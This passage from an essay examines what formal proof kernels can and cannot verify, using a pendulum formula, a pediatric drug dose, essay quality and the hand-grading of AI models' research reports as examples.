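A derivation in physics comes closest to a mathematical proof. For example, a standard equation for a pendulum of length *L* under gravity *g* implies that one full swing takes

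2π√(*L*/*g*)

seconds. For a pendulum one meter long, that is about 2.01 seconds. A kernel could check a derivation of any length, and an expert would have to read only the equation and the result. But the equation assumes small swings. If the pendulum swings 60 degrees to each side, the real time is about 2.15 seconds, or 7 percent longer. A student who wants to know what the equation implies can rely on the proof. A clockmaker also has to know whether the equation fits the clock.

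A medical recommendation may be one sentence long, such as advice to take a certain drug every day. Medical diagnosis is one of the examples Dalrymple and colleagues give, and their specification calls for precise diagnoses and effective treatment. The world model would have to describe the human body and the environmental factors that contribute to disease. That model would be far longer than the recommendation, so a doctor would save no time by reading the model instead.

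Parts of the task are still suitable for formal verification. If a rule allows 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, a program can verify that the dose for a 20-kilogram child is no more than 300 milligrams. The doctor still has to decide whether the rule suits this child, who may have a kidney disease that the rule does not cover. A correct calculation also does not ensure that the child recovers, which is what the patient wants.

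An essay has almost nothing for a kernel to check. A program can confirm that it has 800 words and that its quotations match their sources, but no short formal statement expresses that an essay is fair, perceptive or worth reading. An essay could leave out the most important fact even if every sentence in it were true. Mathematicians face the same limit when they judge whether a theorem is new or important, but they can at least rely on the kernel to check whether it is true.

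### Research work without a kernel

Much of the work that companies want from AI is more like an essay than a theorem. Suppose a research group gives six AI models the same ten tasks from its own work, each requiring a written report. No proof kernel can check these reports, so the group's staff have to read and grade them by hand.

An automatic score could misrepresent this work. A benchmark can usually score only answers that a program can check, such as a number or code that has to pass tests. Two models could tie on such a benchmark even if one wrote much better reports.

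A report might rely on a familiar idea where the task needed a new one, or bury its most important result. A grader needs to know the subject to notice such faults. To see that a report has missed the main finding, for example, the grader has to know the evidence well enough to recognize that finding. No statement at the top of the report can replace this work. If a careful reading takes an hour, grading six models on ten tasks each takes 60 hours, or 120 if the reports are twice as long.

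Using the models as graders would save time, but language models tend to favor their own output, so people would still have to check some of the grades.
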